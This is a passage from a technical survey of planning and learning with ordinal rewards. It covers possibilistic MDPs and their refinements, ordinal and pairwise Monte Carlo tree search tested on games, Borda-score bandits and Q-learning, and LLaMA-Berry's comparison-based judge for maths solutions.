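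Minimums and maximums also never reverse an order. Fargier and colleagues call this property weak monotonicity. If one plan is at least as good as another, it remains so after the planner combines each of them with the same third plan. Quantiles lack this property. In Weng's median example, mixing in a few worse rewards reversed a preference for N over N′. Under possibility grades, mixing can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it, so the planner can choose the best action in a later state before she knows how she will get there, and she has no reason to change it when she arrives.

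Some optimal policies contain poor choices because a policy's score may not reflect preferences between actions. In an example from Sabbadin and colleagues, the most possible failure passes through one state and has a possibility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another state, one action may fail with possibility 0.5 and the other with 0.4, but the policy scores 0.3 with either. Backward induction still picks the better action because it optimizes each state separately, so every policy it returns is also optimal from each later step onwards.

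The calculation takes time proportional to N × S² × A for N steps, S states and A actions, like ordinary backward induction. The planner can skip some of this work because the pessimistic value of an action cannot rise as she checks more next states. She can drop the action as soon as its value is below the best found so far.

When each final state either is a goal or is not, the pessimistic value is the necessity of reaching a goal. Sabbadin and colleagues break ties by the possibility of reaching one. The tie-break matters only when the necessity of reaching a goal is 0 for every action, since any event with a necessity above 0 is fully possible.

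### Processes without a fixed end

Sabbadin (1999), in *A possibilistic model for qualitative sequential decision problems under uncertainty in partially observable environments*, adapted value iteration to processes whose length is not fixed in advance. He grades only the final state and assumes that the planner can always stay in the current state. The algorithm starts with each state's own grade and repeatedly applies the recursion. Values never fall because staying is always an option. Since the scale has finitely many grades, the values stop rising after at most as many rounds as the number of states times the number of grades.

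In Sabbadin's example, a robot has to reach one corner of a small room. The corner has grade 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two squares next to it have grade 0.5, and the other squares have grade 0. A move normally succeeds, but the robot may slide to a neighbouring square. The values and actions stop changing after four rounds, which is about the length of the longest path to the corner.

This algorithm computes the right values but may return the wrong actions. *Qualitative Possibilistic Mixed-Observable MDPs* (Drougard, Farges and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two states, one of which is the goal. From the other state, the planner can either stay or move to the goal with certainty. Once the algorithm has converged, both states have the top value, since the goal is reachable from either. Staying and moving therefore both lead to a state with the top value, and a planner who breaks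 the tie in favour of staying never reaches the goal. Ordinary MDPs without discounting have the same problem.

Their remedy is to record a new action for a state only in a round that strictly raises its value. Moving raised the value of the starting state, so the planner keeps that action. Drougard and colleagues prove that the corrected algorithm returns an optimal policy for the optimistic criterion. They leave the question open for the pessimistic criterion, where a proof has to deal with all the bad histories instead of just constructing one good one.

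### States the planner can't observe

Often the planner doesn't know which state she is in and has to infer it from observations. In the probabilistic model, her belief assigns a probability to every state, and she plans over beliefs. Even with two states there are infinitely many beliefs, which makes these problems very hard to solve exactly. Sabbadin's main point in 1999 was that there are only finitely many possibilistic beliefs, because each belief assigns every state one of finitely many grades.

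The planner updates such a belief in two stages. After an action, each state gets the grade of the most possible way of reaching it. After an observation, each state gets the lower of that grade and the possibility of the observation in that state. The planner then raises the highest of the resulting grades to the top grade. Sabbadin concedes that possibility theory has no universally accepted rule for learning from evidence. He chose this one because it uses only the order of the grades.

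In his example, the robot in the room now sees only the walls around its square, and at the start it could be anywhere. Only eight beliefs can arise from this initial uncertainty. The best policy starts by moving down. The policy's pessimistic utility is 0.8 because the robot's slides have possibility 0.2.

The number of beliefs is finite but can be very large. With L grades and S states there are Lˢ − (L − 1)ˢ, since at least one state must be fully possible. Drougard and colleagues reduce this number by separating what the planner observes from what she doesn't. In their example, a robot on a grid always knows its position but not which of two targets is the right one. A 3 × 3 grid gives 18 states, and with five grades there are about 3.7 trillion beliefs. Keeping beliefs only about the targets leaves 9 positions times 9 beliefs, or 81 combinations.

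They then compared this model with APPL, a planner that uses probabilities, on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot starts in one corner, and the targets are in the two adjacent corners. At every step the robot analyses pictures of both targets, and the pictures become less reliable with distance. It earns 100 for reaching the right target and loses 1 per step. The probabilistic planner used a model in which pictures are almost always right from nearby and right about half the time from very far away. But in the simulations, the pictures were wrong more often than right whenever the robot was more than four squares from both targets.

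Over 10,000 simulated runs, this error reduced the probabilistic planner's reward more than the possibilistic planner's. The possibilistic planner also earned more reward when the robot started with a strong belief in the wrong target and distant pictures were wrong 80 percent of the time. The probabilistic robot updated its belief slightly after every picture. It walked to the wrong target, discovered the mistake there, then lost its correct belief to bad pictures while crossing the middle of the grid. The possibilistic robot ignored any picture less reliable than the best one it already had. At very high error rates, the probabilistic robot's performance improved somewhat because it reached the wrong target sooner and discovered the mistake there.

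The result mainly shows how planners perform when their models are wrong, though Drougard and colleagues take it as evidence that possibilistic models sometimes perform better in practice. The possibilistic planner's model was also wrong, since it ranked a correct picture above a false one even at distances where false ones were more common. But it correctly ranked near pictures above far ones, and it relied only on that ranking. With accurate sensor data, ignoring weak evidence is a disadvantage. A picture that is right 60 percent of the time gives the robot little information, but the majority of 25 such independent pictures is right about 85 percent of the time, whereas the possibilistic robot would learn no more from all 25 than from one.

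The experiment also combines optimism and pessimism. The planner evaluates the outcomes of its actions optimistically, which Drougard and colleagues consider safe because the robot can't get stuck in a bad state. It evaluates its beliefs pessimistically, so a belief counts as good only if a bad state is nearly impossible. Without this pessimism, the robot would have no reason to gather information. Sabbadin prefers pessimism for the actions as well, because it can guarantee that the process ends in a state that isn't completely unsatisfactory.

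### Which criteria keep decision trees easy

A decision tree has a branch for every possible sequence of choices and chance events. The number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree, so a planner can't compare them all when the tree is large. Fargier and colleagues identified the possibilistic criteria for which backward induction finds an optimal strategy without comparing every strategy.

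It works for the pessimistic and optimistic utilities and for Giang and Shenoy's pairs of grades, and finds a best strategy in polynomial time. It also works for likely dominance, which compares two plans by how possible or how certain it is that one does at least as well as the other. Under that rule indifference isn't transitive, but strict preference is, which is enough for a planner who needs only one best strategy.

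The Choquet integral, which combines possibilities with numeric utilities, fails, and finding the best strategy for it is NP-hard. Fargier and colleagues show why with two lotteries over outcomes worth 0, about a half, and 1:

| Lottery | Possibility of 0 | Possibility of the middle outcome | Possibility of 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.2 | 0.5 (worth 0.51) | 1 | 0.653 |
| L′ | 0.1 | 0.6 (worth 0.5) | 1 | 0.650 |

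Now suppose the planner reaches the lottery only through a chance event of possibility 0.55, and otherwise almost certainly gets 1. The event caps every later possibility at 0.55, which doesn't affect L but lowers the 0.6 in L′ to 0.55 and raises the value of L′ to 0.675. The better choice therefore depends on how the planner reaches the lottery, so she can't fix it in advance. This happens because the criterion adds up utilities while capping possibilities. Using numbers alone doesn't cause it, since ordinary expected utility also uses numbers and allows backward induction.

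Fargier and colleagues also cover a criterion for probabilities and utilities known only by order of magnitude, as powers of some tiny number. The exponents add along a branch, so two rare events in a row are rarer than one, which corrects the pessimistic criterion's mistake about long runs of risky actions. Backward induction works here too. But the planner has to treat the exponents as quantities she can add, and fifty ways of failing still count the same as one.

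A possibilistic MDP can have far more histories than states, so writing it out as a tree would make even the easy criteria slow to optimize. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* that a process with h steps can contain on the order of (S × A)ʰ histories. The recursions avoid enumerating these histories by working directly on the states.

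### Drowning over many steps

The drowning effect, in which one state determines a policy's utility and hides all other differences, gets worse over many steps. A process with 25 states and 4 actions in each has about 10¹⁵ stationary deterministic policies, yet with five grades their utilities from a given starting state take at most five values. In the two-state example, every policy that starts in state 2 has utility 0, whatever actions it takes afterwards.

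*Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a startup owner who is rich and unknown, a state with grade 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If she saves, she either stays in that state or, with possibility 0.2, becomes poor (grade 0.3). She can instead advertise once, which makes her rich and famous (grade 0.7), and then save, which at worst makes her unknown again. Over two steps, advertising first never leaves her worse off than she started, but both policies have optimistic and pessimistic utilities of 0.5 because no history can be graded higher than her starting state.

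This refinement extends the lexicographic comparison for single decisions to policies. For the optimistic utility, the planner lists all of each history's satisfaction and possibility grades from worst to best. It then orders each policy's histories from best to worst and compares two policies entry by entry. The best history under saving gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, and the best one under advertising gives 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 1, 1, so advertising ranks higher because its second entry is larger. The refined order agrees with every strict preference of the optimistic utility, and a policy that dominates another always ranks above it.

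The same paper's pessimistic version has a flaw. It replaces each possibility with 1 minus that possibility and sorts each list from best to worst, so a history's highest satisfaction grade can come first, although a pessimist should look at the lowest first. Suppose one policy is certain to give grades 0.5, 1 and 0, and another is certain to give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their pessimistic utilities are 0 and 0.5, but the refined rule ranks the first policy higher, contrary to the proposition that it never overturns the original ranking. The rule works as intended if only the final state has a grade.

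Complete lists quickly become too long to compute with, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Ben Amor and colleagues keep only the first l histories and the first c entries of each. With l = c = 1 this is the plain optimistic utility, and larger values distinguish more policies. They prove that shortening the lists at every step gives the same result as shortening them once at the end, which keeps the computation polynomial. Shortening also makes the method usable for processes that never end, because the lists stop changing after finitely many rounds, so the cut-off plays the role of a discount factor.

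They tested the optimistic version on random problems with 25 states, 4 actions, two possible successors per action and five grades, using 100 problems for each setting. Keeping 200 histories and 200 entries gave the same solution as the complete lists in about 90 percent of cases. Agreement declined as the number of steps grew, but at 25 steps it was still at least 70 percent. These figures measure how well short lists replace long ones, but not how much better the resulting policies are than those of the plain criterion.

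The running times were short. Policy iteration, which evaluates a complete policy and then improves it, needed about half as many rounds as value iteration and slightly less time.

| Histories and entries kept | Policy iteration, seconds | Rounds | Value iteration, seconds | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.029 | 3.2 | 0.030 | 6.75 |
| 4, 4 | 0.042 | 4.33 | 0.052 | 9.25 |
| 6, 6 | 0.064 | 5.6 | 0.082 | 16.11 |
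| 10, 10 | 0.091 | 9.7 | 0.100 | 20.2 |

The finite-horizon paper shows that expected utility can represent the refined criteria in problems with a fixed number of steps, using very widely spaced probabilities and utilities. Fargier and Sabbadin had already shown this for single decisions.

### Ranked likelihoods or known frequencies

Ben Amor and colleagues note that a planner can estimate transition probabilities by simulating a process many times, but may not be able to estimate possibility grades this way. They suggest getting the grades from experts by asking them to compare a guaranteed outcome with a possibilistic lottery. These comparisons also place likelihoods and outcomes on a common scale. When a simulation takes too many resources to run often, experts can grade the few samples it produces.

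The grades are useful when there are no past cases from which to estimate probabilities. Drougard and colleagues describe a robot that enters an unfamiliar room and has to find the exit. The exit is almost certainly in a wall, but it might be a staircase in the middle of the floor. A probabilistic planner must give the staircase some small probability, because no observation can raise a probability of zero. She has no basis for choosing between one in a thousand and one in a million, yet the choice can change the robot's route considerably. A possibilistic planner only has to judge the staircase less plausible than a door.

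Drougard and colleagues accept that their framework can be inappropriate when frequencies are known. In the two-state example, the risky action has even odds, which the possibilistic model represents as two fully possible successor states. The pessimist then avoids the risky policy, although top rewards make up four-fifths of its discounted count. The optimist would still choose it if the system moved to state 2 far more often, as long as she graded staying in state 1 as fully possible. Planners that work with ranges of probabilities fall between the probabilistic and possibilistic approaches, but Drougard and colleagues consider the resulting problems extremely difficult to solve in practice.

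A planner who knows the frequencies can use them and still judge a history by its worst moment. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) gives an algorithm that first minimizes the expected worst cost along a history, then uses further objectives to choose among actions within a small tolerance of the best. Unlike the possibilistic planner, this planner has to remember the worst cost so far, because it affects what she should do next. In the two-state example, once she has received a bottom reward, further risks can't make her worst moment worse.

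An algorithm that averages costs needs numeric ones. With ordinal rewards, a decision maker could maximize the probability that the worst reward of a run reaches a chosen level. This is the quantile criterion applied to histories ranked by their worst reward. The value table needs only one entry per reward level for each state. Like the pessimistic criterion, this approach focuses on the worst step, but it does not treat a one-in-a-thousand risk and an even chance of the same bad outcome as equally possible.

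## Tree search and Q-learning from ordered outcomes

Most of the exact methods described so far, including the possibilistic recursions, compute a value for every state. That is feasible for thousands of states, but board games and video games have far more. A program can instead plan only from the current position, judging each move by simulating what might follow. The best-known method of this kind is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which the Go program AlphaGo used.

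### Where the numbers enter

MCTS builds a tree of the positions that can follow from the current one. It repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Selection: starting at the current position, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position with a move it hasn't tried.
2. Expansion: it makes that move and adds the new position to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays random moves from there until the game ends or it reaches a depth limit. Such a trial game is a rollout.
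4. Backpropagation: it adds the result to the record of every move on the path.

In the selection step, the program takes the move a with the highest value of

X(a) + 2C √(2 ln n / n(a))

where X(a) is the average result of the move so far, n is the number of visits to the position, and n(a) is the number of times the program has tried the move there. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the program has rarely tried. The formula adapts UCB, a standard rule for bandit problems, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. C is often 1/√2, which guarantees convergence if all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

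The spacing of the rewards first matters when they are averaged. Suppose a quiet move always leads to a draw, and a sharp move wins 40 percent of its rollouts and loses the rest.

| Win, draw, loss | Quiet move | Sharp move | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 0 | −0.2 | quiet |
| 1, 0, −0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | sharp |

Developers do use both codings. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* notes that they often set a loss to −0.5 to encourage learning.

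The scale of the rewards also matters because the program adds an exploration bonus to each move's average reward. Suppose a win, a draw and a loss are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the program has tried the quiet move 15 times, averaging 0.5, and the sharp move 5 times, with two wins and three losses. The quiet move scores 0.5 + 0.89 = 1.39 and the sharp one 0.4 + 1.55 = 1.95, so the program tries the sharp move again. If every reward is ten times as large, the scores are 5.89 and 5.55, and the program tries the quiet move instead. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change which move is best, but it can change which move the program tries next. Developers therefore usually rescale rewards to run from 0 to 1.

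Many games are too long for a rollout to reach the end, so the program stops after a fixed number of moves and scores the position with a heuristic. This is a rough numeric estimate of how promising the position is, and someone has to invent it too.

Averaging is also known to make agents too cautious. In a platform game, for example, a character has to jump over deadly gaps to reach the goal. A successful jump brings it a little further, a failed one kills it, and standing still is safe but achieves nothing. A few deaths pull the average for jumping below the average for standing still, so the character often stays where it is, which researchers have called cowardly behavior.

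### Choosing moves in pairs

Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replaced the numeric results with comparisons. Each node of their tree keeps a table of how often each move has beaten each other move there. From this table the program computes an optimistic win rate for every pair of moves:

w(i, j) / (w(i, j) + w(j, i)) + √(α ln t / (w(i, j) + w(j, i)))

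Here w(i, j) is the number of times move i has beaten move j, t is the number of comparisons so far, and α controls exploration. The formula comes from research on dueling bandits, in which a learner tries two options at a time and finds out only which one won.

The program first picks a move whose optimistic win rate is at least one half against every rival, so that move could still be the best. It then picks the rival with the highest optimistic win rate against that move. It plays on from both moves, compares the two final positions, and gives a win to the move that led to the better one, or half a win to each if they tie. It passes the better result up to the parent node and compares it there with the result of the parent's other move.

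Joppen and colleagues tried other ways of choosing which result to pass up the tree, and found this one substantially better in preliminary experiments. It suits a puzzle without chance, since the player can always take the better continuation. When chance is involved, it overrates positions that offer several moves. If two moves each win half the time, the better of their two results is a win three times out of four, so the position looks better than one whose only move wins 60 percent of the time.

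The method takes a lot of computation because each of the two chosen moves leads to a node where the program again chooses two. When ordinary MCTS visits a path of ten nodes and plays one rollout, the pairwise version can visit 1,023 nodes and play 512 rollouts. The doubling stops where the program's estimates clearly favor one move, because it then picks that move twice and needs only one rollout.

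Comparing all pairs within a node also takes time. Ordinary MCTS needs ten rollouts for a first estimate of ten moves, but ten moves form 45 pairs. Later research on dueling bandits has reduced the number of comparisons needed. The algorithm in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) finds a winner with a kind of knockout tournament, and its expected number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of options, for a given error probability and gap between options. This doesn't affect the doubling from one level of the tree to the next.

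Tree search also returns a single choice when preferences form a cycle, so its result doesn't reveal the cycle. Take Weng's three policies, where N beats N′, N′ beats N″ and N″ beats N. If the player first decides whether to take N″ or go on to a choice between N and N′, the search picks N in the later position, finds that N″ beats it, and chooses N″. If the first decision is instead whether to take N or N′, the search chooses that policy by the same reasoning, so the result depends only on the order of the decisions.

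### A test on the 8-puzzle

Joppen and colleagues tested their pairwise program on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid until they are in order. The program lost if it had not solved the puzzle after 100 moves. The baseline was ordinary MCTS with a heuristic that adds up each tile's distance from its place, plus two moves for every pair of tiles that block each other in a row or column. The pairwise program used the heuristic only to tell which of two positions was better.

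They gave both programs the same number of simulated moves per decision, testing ten values from 100 to 5 million. For each value, they tried four rollout lengths (5, 10, 25 and 50 moves) and ten exploration settings, and ran every combination 100 times.

With 1,000 simulated moves or fewer, both programs lost most games, and the numeric one did somewhat better. With more moves and the best settings for each, the pairwise program usually had a slightly higher win rate. Its advantage was larger with mediocre settings. A setting better than 80 percent of the others came close to the best one for the pairwise program but fell well short for the numeric program, which got stuck in local optima under most settings. With very large budgets and poor settings, the pairwise program improved more slowly, probably because of the doubling.

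The pairwise program did about as well as its rival, despite the doubling and having less information. But its comparisons came from the numeric heuristic, so the experiment measures what a program loses by ignoring the size of the differences, not how well the search would work with comparisons from a person, who couldn't supply thousands of them for each move.

### Keeping a record of every outcome

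A single rollout is enough if outcomes can be placed on a common ordered scale, because the program can compare it with the rollouts it has already played. Joppen and Fürnkranz use this in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, which they published in 2019 and revised in 2021. Instead of an average, each move in a node keeps a count of how often it has led to each outcome. From these counts the program estimates Pr(a beats b), the winning probability of move a against move b, with ties as half. The value of a move is its average winning probability against the other moves in the node:

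B(a) = (1 / (k − 1)) Σ Pr(a beats b)

with k moves and the sum running over all b other than a. This is the Borda score, after a voting method that ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat on the voters' ballots. The program puts B(a) in place of the average X(a) in the selection formula and leaves everything else as it was. Since the score always lies between 0 and 1, the exploration bonus needs no rescaling.

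In an example from the 2019 version, a node has two moves with three rollouts each.

| Move | Results | Average | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1, 1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| b | 0.3, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.3 | 2/3 |

Ordinary MCTS favors a because of its one excellent result. That result beats all three of b's, but a's other two results lose to all three, so a wins only three of the nine pairings and ordinal MCTS favors b. Changing a's best result from 1 to 0.5 would lower its average to 0.23 and make ordinary MCTS favor b, but the Borda scores would stay the same.

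In the platform game, the ordinal program jumps if jumping leads to the better outcome more often than standing still does. Joppen and Fürnkranz present this as a fix for cowardly play, but they acknowledge in the 2021 version that the example can be inverted so that ordinary MCTS makes the right choice. The ordinal program would also take a jump that gains one step but kills the character 45 percent of the time.

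### Rivals as the benchmark

The Borda score belongs with the reference point criterion because it ranks the moves at a node against a single benchmark, the average of all the moves' distributions, with ties counted as half. Including a move among its own rivals doesn't change the ranking, since every move would score one half against itself. Because all the moves at a node share the same benchmark, their ranking can't contain a cycle. In Weng's cycle, N scores 0.385, N′ 0.5 and N″ 0.615, so the program picks N″, even though N′ beats it by 51 to 49.

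The benchmark depends on which moves are available, so adding a move that nobody would choose can change the order of the others. In the two-state example, the risky policy scores 0.8 and the safe one 0.2 when they are the only options. Now add moves that always earn something between the bottom and the middle reward. The safe policy beats each of them every time, and the risky one beats them 80 percent of the time. With three such moves, both policies score 0.8. With four, the safe policy scores 0.84 and the risky one still scores 0.8, so the program takes the safe policy instead.

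Games have many such moves. Walking into a wall often has the same effect as standing still, and each redundant button increases that outcome's weight in the benchmark. A designer could merge moves that lead to the same position, but when the game involves chance or the resulting positions differ slightly, it's not obvious which moves to merge.

### Four treatments

The 2021 version first tests the Borda score on a bandit problem with four medical treatments. Death counts as 0 and perfect health as 1.

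| Treatment | Outcome | Average | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% perfect health, 20% death | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dangerous | 20% perfect health, 80% death | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| None | always 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Mild | always 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.67 |

Each program treated 500 patients per run, and Joppen and Fürnkranz averaged 20 runs for each of 11 exploration settings. They compared ordinary UCB, a version of UCB that uses the Borda score (O-UCB), and MultiSBM, an earlier method that learns only from comparisons between successive choices. They also added their own rule, OH-UCB, which compares deaths first.

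| Rule | Best average wellbeing | Deaths at that setting | Fewest deaths at any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.780 | 80.5 | 42.4 |
| O-UCB | 0.784 | 84.5 | 39.8 |
| MultiSBM | 0.730 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| OH-UCB | 0.699 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

O-UCB learned as fast as UCB, and both learned faster than MultiSBM, which can't reuse one result in several comparisons. Ranking and averaging both favor the strong treatment here, so the test can't show when they lead to different choices. The strong treatment has the same distribution as the risky policy in the two-state example, and the mild one is a safe policy whose middle reward is worth 0.7. If the mild treatment had been worth 0.9, UCB would have moved towards it, while O-UCB would have kept giving the strong one.

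O-UCB allows many deaths because, like any rule based on winning probabilities, it ignores how bad a loss is. OH-UCB avoids this by working in stages. It first compares treatments only by whether patients died, and drops every treatment that is significantly worse in a statistical test than the one with the best record. It then compares the remaining treatments on the full wellbeing scale.

This is a lexicographic rule with a tolerance for chance differences. The tolerance shrinks as the number of patients grows, so the rule eventually rejects a treatment for any excess of deaths, however small. Joppen and Fürnkranz argue that numeric rewards can't avoid a trade-off between deaths and cures. But in this test, changing the reward for death from 0 to −1 would have lowered the strong treatment's average to 0.6 and made the mild one best under an averaging rule too. Their argument matters when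 the designer doesn't know in advance how large the penalty has to be.

### Seven video games

The main test of ordinal MCTS used General Video Game AI, a collection of games that programs can play through a common interface. Joppen and Fürnkranz chose seven games they thought the programs could handle. In *Chase*, for example, the player hunts animals that may start attacking it. In *Whackamole* it collects mushrooms and avoids a cat, and in *Zelda* it must find a key and a door among monsters.

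They limited each program to 250, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 calls to the game's simulator per move. For each of the 28 combinations of game and call limit, they tried 36 settings of every search program, played 40 games per setting, and reported the best setting. The 2021 version covers 162,400 games. Outcomes were ranked first by whether the game was won, unfinished or lost, and then by score. For the numeric programs, they coded a loss as 0 to 1/3, an unfinished game as 1/3 to 2/3 and a win as 2/3 to 1, with the score determining the exact value within each range. The ordinal programs used only the order of these values.

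Ordinal MCTS had the best average rank, 1.6, against 2.5 for ordinary MCTS and 3.5 for the pairwise version. YOLOBOT, a specialized program that had won several competitions, ranked 2.6. MIXMAX, which mixes the average with the best result seen to correct cowardice, came last with 4.7. Its method can make a deadly move look good after a single lucky escape. The table shows win rates averaged over the four budgets. It omits *Surround* and *Aliens*, where every program won every game.

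| Game | Ordinal MCTS | MCTS | Pairwise MCTS | YOLOBOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jaws* | 90.6% | 92.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| *Chase* | 60.6% | 51.9% | 35.6% | 75.0% |
| *Boulderchase* | 50.0% | 44.4% | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| *Whackamole* | 99.4% | 100% | 77.5% | 59.4% |
| *Zelda* | 73.8% | 75.6% | 60.6% | 82.5% |

Joppen and Fürnkranz conclude that choosing the move that wins more comparisons works better than choosing the one with the best average. The advantage over ordinary MCTS is mostly in the score. The ordinal program won more often in 7 of the 28 combinations, less often in 6 and equally often in 15, and its overall win rate was 82 percent, against 81 for ordinary MCTS. But it had the higher score in all 15 ties. In *Whackamole* with 10,000 calls, both programs won every game, but the ordinal one averaged 72.5 points and the ordinary one 44.4. In videos of the games, the ordinary program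 often avoided dangerous places where there were points to collect, which fits this pattern.

The pairwise program did worst when it had few calls. In *Boulderchase* it won 17.5 percent of its games with 250 calls and 82.5 percent with 10,000, more than ordinal MCTS's 62.5 percent.

The ordinal program's gain seems to come from comparing outcomes rather than from the scaling of its scores. Those scores always fill the same range, which could explain the gain by making the exploration bonus work well in every node. The 2019 version tested this by rescaling the numeric rewards separately in each node, and the rescaled program had the same average rank as ordinary MCTS, 3.1.

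The ordinal program was also easier to tune. With rollouts of five moves, it did better overall than the best version of ordinary MCTS at eight of nine exploration settings, all except no exploration. But updating the Borda score took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average. A budget measured in simulator calls leaves out this extra time, although the simulator takes up most of the time in these games.

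One disadvantage for the numeric programs was their arbitrary reward coding, which gave equal thirds to lost, unfinished and won games. Joppen and Fürnkranz expect a better coding to improve the results of ordinary MCTS. The comparison is therefore between an ordinal program and a numeric one that uses a plausible first guess at the rewards, as a designer without much time would.

### Scales with too many levels

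In every node, ordinal MCTS stores a count for each outcome level that a move has produced. With five levels this takes little memory. If the outcomes are scores with random noise, almost every rollout adds a new level to the records. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation*, by Joppen, Tilman Strübig and Fürnkranz, limits this growth by sorting outcomes into buckets.

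Without distances, the program can't group outcomes by closeness, so it tries to keep the same number of outcomes in every bucket, which makes the borders between buckets approximate quantiles. Each move starts with one bucket and is allowed about k ln t of them after t outcomes, so with k = 2 it has roughly 14 buckets after 1,000 rollouts. Promising moves therefore get a more detailed record than moves the search rarely visits. When the limit rises, the program splits the fullest bucket at the median of the last three outcomes that fell into it. In tests, storing three outcomes worked better than storing one or more than three.

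This procedure can choose poor splits at the start if a few outcomes repeat often, because it splits at the median of three values. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* also describes a mixed version, which gives each of the first few distinct outcomes its own bucket and then continues by splitting. A third version keeps the first n distinct outcomes as permanent borders, which needs the least memory but is the least accurate.

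The researchers ran all three on *Zelda*, *Whackamole* and *Jaws*, with 100 games for each setting, and added random noise to the scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 10. Most events in these games change the score by one point, so the strongest noise hides them almost completely. Ordinary MCTS got worse as the noise increased and won almost no games at the highest level. The ordinal programs kept winning, including 60 to 90 percent of their *Jaws* games, though their scores fell. In *Whackamole* they won more often with noise, because it hid the points for mushrooms that would have drawn them towards the cat. In *Zelda* they won less often because they had trouble finding the key.

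An ordinal record limits the effect of one extreme value. A score that is wrong by 30 points shifts the average of ten rollouts by three points, but it counts as only one win or loss in an ordinal record.

Bucketing itself made no significant difference. The ordinal program without buckets played about as well and completed about as many rollouts, usually fewer than 4,000 per move. With so few rollouts, processing the long records takes little time compared with running the simulator. Bucketing's memory savings would matter in longer searches, which the researchers did not test.

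### Q-learning on distributions

Zap and colleagues applied the Borda score to reinforcement learning. Like the Q-learning program with a tutor, theirs keeps a vector of discounted counts for every state and action. After each step it moves the vector part of the way towards

e + γ D(s′, a′)

where e is the vector for the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and D(s′, a′) is the vector of the best action in the next state. To decide which action is best, the program divides each vector by its total and computes the Borda scores of the resulting distributions. No tutor answers any questions.

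An ordinal version of the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, is meant for problems with too many states for a table. It uses a separate network for each action, and each network predicts a whole distribution.

Dividing by the total removes the episode's length. In the two-state example with a third action, quitting earns the middle reward once and ends the process, while the safe policy earns it forever. Both earn only middle rewards, so the program would rate them the same. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, but otherwise the designer needs to add a reward level for stopping early.

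Zap and colleagues tested both versions on two standard control problems. In CartPole, the program moves a cart to keep a pole upright, with a maximum score of 200. In Acrobot, it swings a two-jointed arm up to a given height. They compared the ordinal programs with ordinary ones trained on either the original rewards or modified rewards, for which they subtracted the lowest reward and divided by 100.

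| Test | Ordinal | Original rewards | Modified rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, Q-table, 10,000 episodes | reaches 200 first | reaches 200 later | much worse |
| Acrobot, Q-table, 10,000 episodes | wins about 30% | similar | much worse |
| CartPole, network, 160 episodes | close to 150 | close to 150 | below 100 |
| Acrobot, network, 1,000 episodes | wins nearly 100% | similar | wins 60% |

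In Acrobot, the ordinary programs with the original rewards learned faster at first, and the ordinal ones caught up later. After 1,000 episodes of CartPole, all three networks performed about the same. The ordinal Q-table took about twice as long to train on CartPole and about 50% longer on Acrobot. The networks took nearly the same time to train for 1,000 episodes of CartPole (about 4.3 hours each), but on Acrobot the ordinal version needed 13 hours instead of 6.5.

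The experiment with modified rewards is the main evidence that an ordinal program is safer when nobody has tuned the rewards. The modification makes the rewards very small and shifts their zero, which can slow down learning and, where episodes differ in length, change the best policy. But it keeps all the ratios between the gaps, so it doesn't represent a designer who has put the middle reward in the wrong place. The experiment therefore shows that the ordinal program is insensitive to scale, but it provides little evidence about bad spacing. A test of spacing would stretch some gaps and shrink others.

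The Borda score also doesn't stop a program from accepting more deaths in exchange for more cures, although Zap and colleagues wanted ordinal rewards partly to prevent this. A designer who wants to rule out deaths needs something like the staged test in OH-UCB.

### From comparisons back to numbers

In all of these experiments, the ordered outcomes came from numbers, which the baselines needed: a heuristic, a game's score or the rewards of a control problem. Programs often performed almost as well, and sometimes better, when they ignored the distances between outcomes. The experiments didn't test how the methods perform when no numbers exist and someone has to rank the outcomes directly. A search compares thousands of outcomes for every move, so it needs an automatic way to rank them.

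Later work has trained such judges. *LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied tree search to mathematics problems. Each node is a complete solution, and in each move a language model criticizes a solution and rewrites it. A second, smaller model predicts which of two solutions is better. The program counts how many other solutions each one beats, directly or through a chain of wins, ranks the solutions by this count, and converts the ranks into evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. It combines each score with the solution's win rate against its neighbors in the tree, then proceeds as in ordinary MCTS.

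An open model with 8 billion parameters solved 24.8 percent of the competition problems in OlympiadBench by majority vote over eight answers. With the search, it solved 47.2 percent at the smaller of two search sizes and 55.1 percent at the larger. The gain comes from the search, the rewriting and the judge together. Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons because scoring standards vary from problem to problem, but they assume that the preferences contain no cycles. If three solutions form a cycle, each beats the other two through a chain of wins, and the program has to break the tie another way. The evenly spaced scores amount to a uniform benchmark over the solutions found so far, so each new solution changes the scores of the old ones.

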